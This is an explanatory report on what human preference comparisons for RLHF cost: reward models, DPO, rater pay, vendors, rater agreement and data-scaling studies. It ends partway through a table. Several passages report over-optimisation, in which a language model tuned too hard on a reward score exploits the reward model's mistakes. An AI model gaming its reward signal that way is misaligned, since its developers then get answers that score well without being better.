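# The cost of human preference data for aligning language models, and of expert raters in particular

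## How human judgements are used to train language models

Preference data is a collection of judgements about which of two answers to the same question is better. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to make these judgements and then train their models to give the kind of answer people chose. The cost depends a good deal on who does the judging. Almost anyone can say which of two birthday poems reads better, but deciding which of two dosage recommendations is safe requires a doctor.

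Developers first train a language model on a huge body of writing to predict what comes next. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that the model at this stage tends to reproduce whatever patterns the writing contained, including harmful and biased ones. Aligning the model means changing its behaviour to fit people's goals and values. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to prefer. The standard account of the method is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT with a team of about 40 contractors.

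### One comparison, step by step

A comparison consists of a prompt (the text a user types), two answers from the model, and a rater's choice between them. A rater is a person paid to judge model answers. Suppose the prompt is "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" The developer has the model answer twice, and the answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Answer A warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and advises the user to ask a pharmacist. Answer B says the combination is fine. The rater reads both and picks one. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that raters for Meta's chatbot also wrote the prompts and marked how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better".

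No team of raters can judge every answer a model might give. The developer therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the prediction, because the formula uses only the gap.

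Training then compares the prediction with the rater's choice. The error is −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. If the rater picked A, the error is 0.31 and training slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If the rater picked B, the error is 1.31 and training shifts the scores much more, in the opposite direction. The size of the change is proportional to 1 − P, which is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. A comparison whose outcome the reward model could already predict therefore improves it very little, but the rater's time costs just as much.

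The last step needs no human raters. The language model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts without human labels, after their raters had ranked answers to 33,000. They also subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting version, because a model trained too hard on the score learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. These results were good enough that the rest of the industry followed the same approach.

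Developers can also skip the reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the model in training is to produce it than the starting version was. It puts those scores into the same Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model directly to fit the raters' choices. This saves computing and engineering, but DPO uses the same comparisons, so it does not by itself reduce what developers pay raters.

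### Why raters compare instead of writing or scoring

Developers also pay raters to write some ideal answers. The InstructGPT raters wrote answers for a first round of training on about 13,000 prompts before the comparisons began. But writing a good answer is slower and harder than recognising one. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert treats this as one of the main reasons preference data works so well. It applies even more to experts, whose written answers are the hardest to get.

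Meta stopped collecting human-written answers at 27,540, after its team checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's own answers were often as good. The team then shifted its effort to comparisons and collected 1.4 million of them. A check of 180 examples is weak evidence for such a decision, but the reasoning is sound. Once a model writes about as well as the people paid to write its training examples, another written answer adds little, while a person's choice between two of the model's answers can still provide useful training information.

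Marks out of five are inconsistent, because one rater may give a 4 to an answer that another would give a 5, and the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. Comparing two answers side by side removes much of this inconsistency, because the rater applies the same standard to both. It also works when neither answer is right, or when no right answer exists, as with a poem or the tone of a condolence letter. Almost every developer trains on choices between pairs and keeps marks only as extra information, according to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

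Comparisons are still noisy, especially when the two answers are close in quality. The agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same answer, was 72.6% among the people who produced InstructGPT's training data. Coin-flipping would give 50%. On its own test set, Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater had called one answer significantly better, but 54.7% when the rater saw hardly any difference.

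Showing raters more answers at once is a cheap way to get more comparisons from one sitting. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. But these pairs overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its examples and predicted new choices worse) after a single pass through the data. Thirty-six pairs from one prompt are much less useful than 36 from different prompts, so a comparison of two datasets' sizes needs to account for how many prompts the pairs come from.

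### Why old comparisons lose value

Developers prefer on-policy data, meaning comparisons between answers from the model they are training or a close relative of it. A reward model learns from a particular model's answers, which reflect that model's habits and mistakes. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like the ones the raters judged, so the reward model scores them less reliably, even though training depends on those scores. Meta's team found that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" in this way. It therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, gathering new ones with the latest version of the chatbot before each round of tuning.

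Two recent experiments suggest that preference data and reward models transfer poorly between language models. *CroCo* (2026) used DPO to train EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model, first on pairs of its own answers and then on pairs from a different model. EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own answers, but with the other model's answers it gained at most 1.7 points, and in many settings it did not improve or got slightly worse. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reported a related problem after testing reward models in actual training. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was built from a different base model than the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts. A developer therefore cannot count on reusing someone else's reward model, even one with a high test score.

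The rule that models learn more from their own answers has exceptions, which matter for the budget. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on either fresh pairs of their own answers or pairs from a fixed public collection. Llama-3, which Meta had already tuned for chat, gained 9.5 points on a standard test from its own answers and 3.1 from the fixed set. Zephyr, which had been trained only on written examples, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the fixed set. After that first round on the fixed set, a second round on its own answers added 12.5 points, while a second round on the fixed set added 3.0. The smallest model, Phi-2, got slightly worse when it started on its own answers.

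Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied data early in its tuning and high-quality data later. An automatic preference model made all the choices in their experiment, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to human raters. Still, the pattern is plausible and fits Meta's experience, since the Llama 2 team mixed older public comparisons into its training data and saw no harm. A developer can probably start with old, cheap comparisons and save its money for fresh ones later, but it can't rely on a single dataset indefinitely.

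### Preference data is one item on a longer bill

Human data is everything that developers pay people to produce for training, including comparisons, written answers, criteria for judging answers, difficult tasks, and simulated workplaces in which a model can practise. The mix has been changing. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 on people who work for the data company Mercor, describes a project on which several hundred workers invented user questions, wrote ideal answers and listed in detail what made each answer ideal. A single task took hours. None of this work produces preference data in the strict sense. Demand in China has also moved from labelling towards tasks, practice environments and programs that check a model's work, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) from the business site 虎嗅网.

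Published spending figures seldom separate preference data from other spending. Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* puts the market at about $9.3 billion for 2026, including datasets, managed services and software platforms. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) relays rough estimates from investors and insiders of over $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. The 2025 figure is higher than the 2026 one, which suggests how imprecise these numbers are. Neither isolates what developers pay for comparisons, so neither can show that preference data is getting more expensive.

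Developers still buy human comparisons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, lists "preference selection" among the jobs that outside workers do for the company, according to a clause reproduced on ConductAtlas, a website that collects company policies. Lambert's textbook says it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people.

### Who does the judging

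Most developers recruit raters through vendors, companies that find the workers, train them on the developer's instructions and deliver the finished data. OpenAI found its InstructGPT raters on the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI. Scale AI was one of the largest vendors for years, but Meta has since mostly absorbed it, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Surge AI counts hundreds of thousands of gig workers. Mercor has a network of more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. A speaker at a 2026 industry conference, whose talk AI Engineer summarises, said that big developers use 20 to 30 vendors because they do not trust any single one to keep up quality as volume grows.

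Vendors hire specialist raters for their professional qualifications and generalist raters without regard to them. Hourly pay ranges from about $12 for simple tasks to the $400 that recruiters now advertise for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Whether a job needs the more expensive specialists depends on what the judgement is for, a distinction drawn by Coyne. A rater who applies the developer's own policy mainly needs clear instructions. A rater who gives evidence about a fact, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with a certain tablet, needs to know the subject. If raters are meant to represent the public, a panel of professors would be the wrong choice at any price, because the raters need to be a representative sample.

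Developers also have substitutes for the human comparison. In AI feedback, a language model (the AI rater), rather than a person, compares or scores the answers. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, often written by a specialist, for judging the answers to one prompt. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as running a test on a piece of code or comparing the answer to a sum with the known answer.

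When developers pay people to compare responses, the total cost is the price of one comparison multiplied by the number of comparisons in each round of collection and the number of rounds. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 rounds by Lambert's count, or about 100,000 a round. Reducing one of these three quantities often changes another. If cheaper raters make more mistakes, for example, the developer needs more comparisons to train an equally good reward model.

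## What a single human comparison costs

Developers rarely publish what they pay for comparisons, but the price is easy to estimate from its parts. A rater earns an hourly wage and spends a few minutes on each judgement. Developers often have several raters judge the same pair of answers. The overhead multiplier, which is what the buyer pays divided by what the rater receives, covers the vendor's margin, checking and rejected work. Fixed costs, such as writing the instructions, come on top and weigh less on each pair as the batch grows. For one pair of answers:

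cost per pair = (hourly pay × hours per judgement × raters per pair × overhead multiplier) + (fixed costs ÷ number of pairs)

Suppose a generalist rater earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes on each judgement, which comes to $1.00 in pay. Having three raters judge the same pair raises the pay to $3.00, and a multiplier of 1.5 brings the total to $4.50 before fixed costs. The buyer therefore pays $4.50 per pair but $1.50 per comparison, so prices quoted in these two units can differ by a factor of three for identical work.

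These are round numbers for illustration, and $20 an hour is near the bottom of the $12 to $400 that raters can earn. Because the first four parts are multiplied together, modest changes compound quickly. For example, a pair that takes six minutes and goes to five raters costs $15 at the same wage and multiplier.

### What lengthens a judgement

Raters spend much of their time reading, and some newer datasets require much more of it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40,476 labelled pairs that Nvidia released for anyone to use. On average, a rater had to read 2,638 characters of earlier conversation and two answers of 1,695 characters each, or about 6,000 characters in total. The average for Nvidia's previous set, released in 2024, was about 3,700. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, reading takes about 4.2 minutes per pair for the newer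 set and 2.6 for the older one. Three minutes per pair is therefore probably too low for the newer set. At 4.2 minutes, the $4.50 pair costs $6.30.

Individual comparisons also varied widely around the averages. The earlier conversation could be up to 2,000 words long, and pairs about programming averaged about 7,500 characters in total. Besides reading, Nvidia's raters wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice, and their instructions encouraged them to check factual claims online. Those judging code also checked whether it had enough comments and followed established coding styles.

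Software can shorten the work considerably. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that their raters took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per judgement, which at $20 an hour is 6 cents to $1.67. The raters could consult search engines and language models, and for many questions with a clear right answer, a language model marked each response correct or incorrect before the rater saw it. Wang and colleagues banned language models. The ban makes each judgement slower, but it helps keep the buyer from paying human rates for an AI's opinion.

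### Why several raters judge the same pair

Adding a second and third rater catches mistakes. Suppose one of the two answers is better, and each rater picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 72.6% agreement rate among InstructGPT's raters implies that p is about 84%. A majority of three raters is then right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 93%. A majority of five is right 97% of the time.

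In the worked example, one rater costs $1.50 and is wrong on 16% of pairs. Adding two raters for $3.00 cuts the errors to 7%. Adding two more for another $3.00 only cuts them to about 3%, so the returns fall quickly.

The developer could also spend the $4.50 on single judgements of three different pairs. This may well be better value for training, because a reward model learns from thousands of pairs and random mistakes partly cancel out. Repeated ratings matter more in a test set, where a wrong label lowers a good model's score. Nvidia nevertheless paid for three to five judgements on every pair in a training set.

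### Checking, rejection and fixed costs

A multiplier of 1.5 is possible even with a moderate vendor markup. If the vendor adds 25% to the raters' pay, checking adds another 10%, and the buyer rejects one judgement in ten after the rater has done the work, the multiplier is 1.25 × 1.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.53. Sarr (2025), in the blog post *The Economics of Alignment*, puts platform fees at 20% to 30% and suggests that hidden costs can double or triple the direct expense, but gives no source for either claim. Vendors pass on very different shares of their revenue to raters, so the 1.5 is an assumption rather than an industry average.

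Rejecting 10% of judgements raises the cost of each accepted one by 11%, and rejecting 30% raises it by 43%. When a pair had more than three judgements, Wang and colleagues kept only the three that agreed most with each other, so a pair with five raters left two paid judgements unused. They dropped the whole pair if any rater had called both answers invalid, or if the three remaining judgements still differed widely. They released the surviving pairs that averaged out to a tie, but didn't train their reward models on them. A cost estimate can count the discarded judgements as extra raters or include them in the multiplier, but doing both would count them twice.

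The fixed costs begin with the instructions. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes intricate documents full of priorities and corner cases, which the buyer and the vendor agree on before work starts. The developer also needs an interface that shows raters the answers, and it has to keep the model running if raters converse with it live. If these costs total $50,000, they add $5.00 per pair to a batch of 10,000 pairs and 50 cents per pair to a batch of 100,000.

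Recruitment and training costs depend on the number of raters, and large projects can use thousands. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. At three to five judgements a pair, the released set represents between 121,000 and 202,000 judgements, or an average of 19 to 32 per person. If each person had needed one paid hour of training at $20, the training would have cost $128,000, or more than $3 a pair. The real figure may be lower, since some raters probably knew the work from other projects, but a vendor that uses thousands of raters still has a lot of training to pay for.

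### Why published prices differ by a factor of a hundred

Liu and colleagues report the lowest published price, an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair. Fewer than 20 trained raters labelled the pairs, along with several of the paper's authors, who were unpaid. The team concentrated on clear-cut questions and discarded pairs that a rater could not decide. If the most expensive pairs were also the slowest, 70 cents for five minutes is $8.40 an hour, so either the wages were low or few judgements took that long.

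An older figure of 67 cents is still cited. Sarr attributes it to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that labelling by a language model was more than ten times cheaper than human labelling. He applies the figure to Llama 2 and says the total excludes project management, quality control and the labelling platform. Elsewhere in his article, he describes 67 cents as a price for complex work with quality control, so it is unclear what the figure covers. It is best treated as historical, since Lee and colleagues ran their experiments with a Google model from 2023.

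The highest figures are the most recent. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of the textbook, that in 2026 a piece of human preference data costs on the order of $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. He does not say whether these figures include fixed costs and the vendor's margin, or how many raters they pay for, so a price per prompt could cover several judgements.

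| Source | Price | Unit | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | $0.10 to $0.70 | One labelled pair | Work by a small trained team; the authors' own labelling was free |
| Lee and colleagues, according to Sarr | $0.67 | One labelled pair | Labelling; unclear whether quality control is included |
| Lambert | $1 to over $10 | One piece of data, or one prompt | Not stated |
| Worked example above | $4.50 | One pair with three judgements | Pay and overhead, without fixed costs |

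The cost of a comparison can vary this much even when hourly pay is the same. At $20 an hour, one rater who needs 10 seconds costs about 6 cents, while four raters who need five minutes each cost $10 if overhead brings the total to 1.5 times their pay. Time per rater accounts for a factor of 30, the number of raters for a factor of four, and overhead for a factor of 1.5.

A small team working with AI tools on clear-cut questions does a different job from a vendor's workforce judging long conversations, so putting the figures in order of date doesn't show that comparisons have become ten times more expensive. Showing that the price had risen would require following the same kind of judgement, by the same kind of rater, over several years, which none of these sources does.

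Depending on the price per comparison, the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost from $140,000 (at 10 cents each) to $14 million (at $10 each). At the worked example's $1.50, they would cost $2.1 million. Sarr's own estimate for Llama 2 is $300,000 to $670,000, but he rounds the number of comparisons down to a million and leaves out most of the overhead.

### Buying comparisons from a vendor

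Developers that buy from a vendor commit to a schedule as well as a price. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with a delivery every week. Finding a vendor can be difficult, because vendors can organise only so many good raters at a time and favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. They often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Developers have to book raters for mathematics and programming weeks in advance. If they later realise that a newer version of their model would give them more useful comparisons, they can't simply postpone, because the vendor has already planned its raters' time around other customers too.

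During the first weeks, the developer and the vendor find out where the instructions are unclear, so the developer should expect to throw away a larger share of these early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the new comparisons should be visibly improving the model. Lambert's example is a contract of about $500,000, which he considers small. He doesn't say how many pairs it buys, but at $4.50 each it would pay for about 111,000. If the developer discards half of what arrives in the first two weeks, it loses a sixth of the total, and the price of a usable pair rises to $5.40.

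This assumes that the developer is ready to use the rest. Its training software and tests have to work before the first batch arrives, because it needs to train on each batch to find out what the vendor should change. Otherwise, the comparisons go out of date while its engineers get them working. Lambert describes how a first-time team can reach the last weeks without clear gains and still have to collect comparisons between answers from models it doesn't trust. If only two of the six weekly batches end up in training, a usable pair costs $13.50 at the same vendor price.

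Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never contributes to a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of doing business. He also reports that some vendors delivered what they had agreed to only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. This is one practitioner's account, without published contracts to support it, but it suggests that the quoted price per comparison understates the real cost. An inexperienced buyer can easily pay two or three times the quoted price for each comparison it uses.

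### Disagreement, and what extra labels can fix

When raters disagree, the developer has to buy another judgement, throw the pair away, or train on a label that may be wrong. Raters seem to disagree much less in newer datasets than they did in InstructGPT's in 2022, but the figures are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.890, on a scale where 0 means raters agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if each answer wins about half the time.

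Much of this gap may come from the method. Wang and colleagues calculated kappa after removing the outlying judgements and the pairs with large disagreements, so a high score was almost guaranteed. They also used a weighted version, in which the penalty grows with the square of the difference between two judgements. If one rater slightly prefers answer A and another slightly prefers answer B, the score hardly falls, even though they chose opposite answers.

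Liu and colleagues offer a closer comparison with InstructGPT. In their checked set, labels that people made without language models matched the original labels on 81% of the pairs with a fairly objective answer and 76% of the subjective ones. The original raters used AI tools, so this isn't quite the agreement rate between two similar raters. Even so, it suggests that unaided people disagree with a careful label on about a fifth to a quarter of pairs.

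Paying for more raters solves this only if their mistakes are random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many are not, and that people often give a rating without having a settled opinion. In the data they studied, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to nearly the same request in different words. Across three such pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points.

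Ghafouri and colleagues then measured how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to that rater's overall variation. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half, so their errors didn't cancel out. Filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

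The 18.6% figure may overstate the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. The paper's appendix reports a simulation with five raters at a time, in which 17 verdicts flipped when only consistent raters voted and 11 when only inconsistent raters voted. The paper doesn't show how these counts relate to the 18.6%. If the percentage combines all 28, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of verdicts. Consistent raters also aren't necessarily right. Requests within one theme can differ in how dangerous they are, so a rater who draws careful distinctions may look inconsistent by this measure. The raters gave scores out of 100, so the effect may be smaller for comparisons. Verdicts can depend on which raters a developer keeps, but the simulation doesn't show which verdicts were correct.

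Adding raters from the same pool gives a clearer picture of the pool's majority opinion, but that opinion may be wrong, so buying more labels doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. Suppose a request is harmful, but 60% of the available raters would call it harmless. A single rater would be wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three 65%, and a majority of five 68%. At $1.50 per label, using five raters instead of one raises the cost from $1.50 to $7.50 and makes the verdict more likely to be wrong.

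Some of the money would probably be better spent on finding out which raters and questions give stable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other personal traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a vendor can't screen for it when hiring, but it can ask raters some of the same questions again later. In the paper's example, 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. The team leaves open whether filtering out inconsistent raters or giving their answers less weight then produces a better reward model.

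Repeated questions add little to the cost only when each rater does a lot of work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per person. That is trivial for someone who makes 2,000 judgements, but for the 19 to 32 judgements per person in Nvidia's released set, it would add about 50% to 100% more work. This favours a small, steady team over a crowd, but small teams are slow. With fewer than 20 raters, Liu and colleagues produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week. At that rate, 100,000 judgements would take 33 to 50 weeks, which is too long for a developer that needs fresh comparisons for every new version of its model.

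## How the number of comparisons depends on the model

There is little evidence that larger language models need more preference data, although developers do train them on more text. In experiments, each extra batch of comparisons usually helps less than the one before, and a larger reward model tends to learn more from the same batch than a smaller one. The cost can still rise with each generation of models, because developers buy new comparisons for each model and because good answers are harder to tell apart than bad ones.

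### The counts that developers have published

The rankings that OpenAI's raters made for InstructGPT amount to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million overlapping pairs. A year later, Meta had 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, collected in 14 batches for the same family of chatbots. *Llama 2* reports that later batches were generally larger because Meta brought in more raters and they worked faster as they got used to the task. Meta's total reflects how long it kept buying comparisons and how many raters it had, so it is a poor guide to how many comparisons a model of a given size needs.

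Published counts also depend on which comparisons the developer discards. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their training data, describes how Anthropic selected comparisons for the assistant it presented in 2022. Anthropic left out ties and any comparison in which the rater had marked only the weakest available preference, and weighted the rest equally. Before using these comparisons, it trained its reward models on others made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' votes to identify the preferred text. Anthropic therefore paid raters for more comparisons than it used, and also trained its reward models on many that it had not hired raters to make.

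Later developers have disclosed less. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases he knows of are Nvidia's. One of them, HelpSteer3-Preference, has about a thirty-fifth as many pairs as Meta collected for Llama 2. A public dataset may be much smaller than what a developer buys for its best model, so this doesn't show that the number of comparisons has fallen, and no public series of counts shows that it has risen.

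### What more comparisons add

Buying enough human comparisons to measure their value at many dataset sizes would be very expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by replacing the raters with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team kept a tenth for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then tuned a language model to score highly on a small reward model and used the gold model to score the results.

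At first, both scores rise. After a while, the small reward model's score keeps rising but the gold score falls, because the language model has begun to exploit the small model's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found a formula for the gold score when a developer generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest (best-of-n sampling):

gain = d × (α − β × d)

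Here d measures how far the tuned model's answers have moved from those of the starting version. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce the gain. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the maximum gain is 1. A better reward model that halved β would double the maximum gain and let the developer tune the language model twice as far before the gain peaked.

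In the study's experiments, training the reward model on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Methods such as DPO, which skip the reward model, also over-optimise, and a similar formula from the same study fits them too, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

Gao and colleagues also found that reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, all of them improved with more data. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, while training once on four times as many helped substantially, so a developer can't replace new comparisons with more computing. The team did not find a simple formula for the effect of dataset size.

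*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) argues that the best gain a developer can get from M comparisons grows in line with √log M. More comparisons let a developer search a larger set of possible answers, but the best answer improves slowly as the set grows, just as the tallest of 10,000 people is usually only a little taller than the tallest of 1,000.

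To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains, while a straight line explained only 57% for the smallest reward model. The formula still explained about 95% when the team randomly reversed a third of the labels. An ordinary logarithm fitted the smallest model's results almost as well as the square-root version (99.0% against 99.2%), so the exact formula is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns. The curve also starts at 600 comparisons, which suggests that the earlier minimum of 2,000 may be specific to the older models.

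Going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √log M from 2.63 to 3.39, and going from 100,000 to 200,000 raises it to 3.49. At the $1.50 per comparison used earlier, each step costs about $150,000, but the second brings only 13% as much improvement as the first.

One caveat to these figures is that Aouad and colleagues used 300 pairs for every prompt, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. A developer would normally buy comparisons across a far wider variety of prompts, and the variety probably matters a good deal. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on up to 40 solutions to each of about 11,000 mathematics problems. For a given number of solutions, covering more problems worked better than adding solutions to the same ones.

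Hou and colleagues also found that accuracy rose almost linearly as they added problems. This does not rule out diminishing returns, because they varied the number of problems only eightfold, too narrow a range to show where the gains level off. Their labels also recorded whether a solution was correct, while a preference is often a matter of taste. Together, the two results suggest that a developer should spend money on new prompts before buying more pairs for old ones. The quality of the pairs matters too. Liu and colleagues found that adding uncurated data brought almost no improvement.

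The largest experiment used votes from an internet forum instead of paid raters. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) paired answers to the same StackExchange question and treated the one with more net votes as better. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million of these pairs. With more data, models of all sizes steadily improved at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. On tests with known right answers, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving as the data grew, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them.

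With more data, none of the models got better at predicting people's subjective preferences, and some got worse. This is partly because the models relied less on an answer's length and formatting as training went on, while many of the people and AI raters behind the tests preferred long, richly formatted answers. But more data didn't help even after Wang, Lin and colleagues adjusted for style. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that every reward model kept improving, but their reward models learned from the same gold model that later scored the results. Wang, Lin and colleagues instead used one group's votes to predict another group's choices, so additional votes from StackExchange users may only teach a model more about what those users like.

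The point at which extra data stopped helping also depended on the test. When the team used its 72-billion-parameter model to choose the best of 256 answers, the results peaked after 600,000 pairs on one AI-judged test and kept improving until about 10 million on another. The second test's AI rater was instructed to favor concise answers, which the model also tended to score highly. A developer therefore has to decide whose preferences to satisfy before it can work out how many comparisons are enough.

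### Larger reward models and larger language models

The size of the reward model and the size of the language model being tuned affect the need for comparisons differently. Some of the clearest evidence on the reward model comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues, who trained reward models of two sizes on three public preference datasets, with and without first training them on the forum votes. The table shows how often each model predicted the choices of users on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers. The scores are adjusted for style.

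| Reward model | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 63.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion, after forum votes | 64.9% | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| 72 billion parameters | 64.8% | 65.1% | 68.1% |
| 72 billion, after forum votes | 66.7% | 66.9% | 68.9% |

With the same data, the larger model always did better. The larger model with 7,000 comparisons even beat the smaller one with 100,000. The forum votes helped most when other data was scarce, adding 1.9 points to the larger model when it had 7,000 comparisons and 0.8 points at 800,000. The three datasets come from different makers, so differences between columns may reflect quality as well as quantity, but this doesn't affect the comparison between models within a column.

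Gao and colleagues likewise found that larger reward models generally improved faster with additional data. The larger models needed no less data at minimum, though the team warned that this contradicted some of its unpublished results. Neither study suggests that a larger reward model needs more comparisons to reach the same quality.

However, a larger reward model is not always better. Hou and colleagues tuned a language model using reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters. Its average score on five tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 50.7 before tuning to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and 53.5 with the larger one. But the smaller reward model worked better on a test of general helpfulness. The team suspects that the larger one had learned the noise in the preference labels. If so, a developer with a large reward model may benefit more from careful labels than from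 additional ones.

Larger language models benefit less from tuning. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher score and gained less, but over-optimisation set in at almost the same point for both. Hou and colleagues used a fixed reward model of 32 billion parameters and found that the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter language model to 1.9% for one with about 200 billion.

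The smaller gain has two plausible explanations. A stronger model may already do most of what the reward model can teach it, in which case more comparisons of the same kind would be wasted. Or the reward model may be too weak to detect the remaining mistakes, in which case better or more numerous comparisons might help. Neither team tested whether more comparisons restore the gain, so the result doesn't show whether larger language models need more of them.

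More prompts in the final step are unlikely to solve the problem. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts, but most of the improvement on reasoning tests came early in training. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), results got worse when the share of newly collected training prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The reward model scores the answers in this step, so extra prompts add to computing time rather than raters' pay.

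None of these studies gives a usable formula for calculating how many labels a model needs from its parameter count. Gao and colleagues can use the reward model's size to predict the gain, but only for 90,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues relate the gain to the number of comparisons for three small reward models, but they did not vary the language model. Hou and colleagues varied the language model but kept the reward model fixed. Wang, Lin and colleagues varied model size and data but did not ask how much data a model of each size needs to reach a given standard.

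To get a formula relating the number of comparisons to model size, researchers would have to choose a standard of quality and count the human comparisons that language models of several sizes need to reach it. That would be expensive, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences to future work. Until someone does it, a developer's budget of ten times as many comparisons for a model ten times as large is a guess, and probably too high.

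### Paying for the same batch again

New models raise spending mainly because comparisons lose value when the model changes. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 comparisons, about as many as in one of Meta's weekly batches, at $1.50 each, and then releases four models. The table compares four ways of buying comparisons. The last row assumes, for illustration, that the price rises 20% with each release.

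| What the developer buys | First model | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
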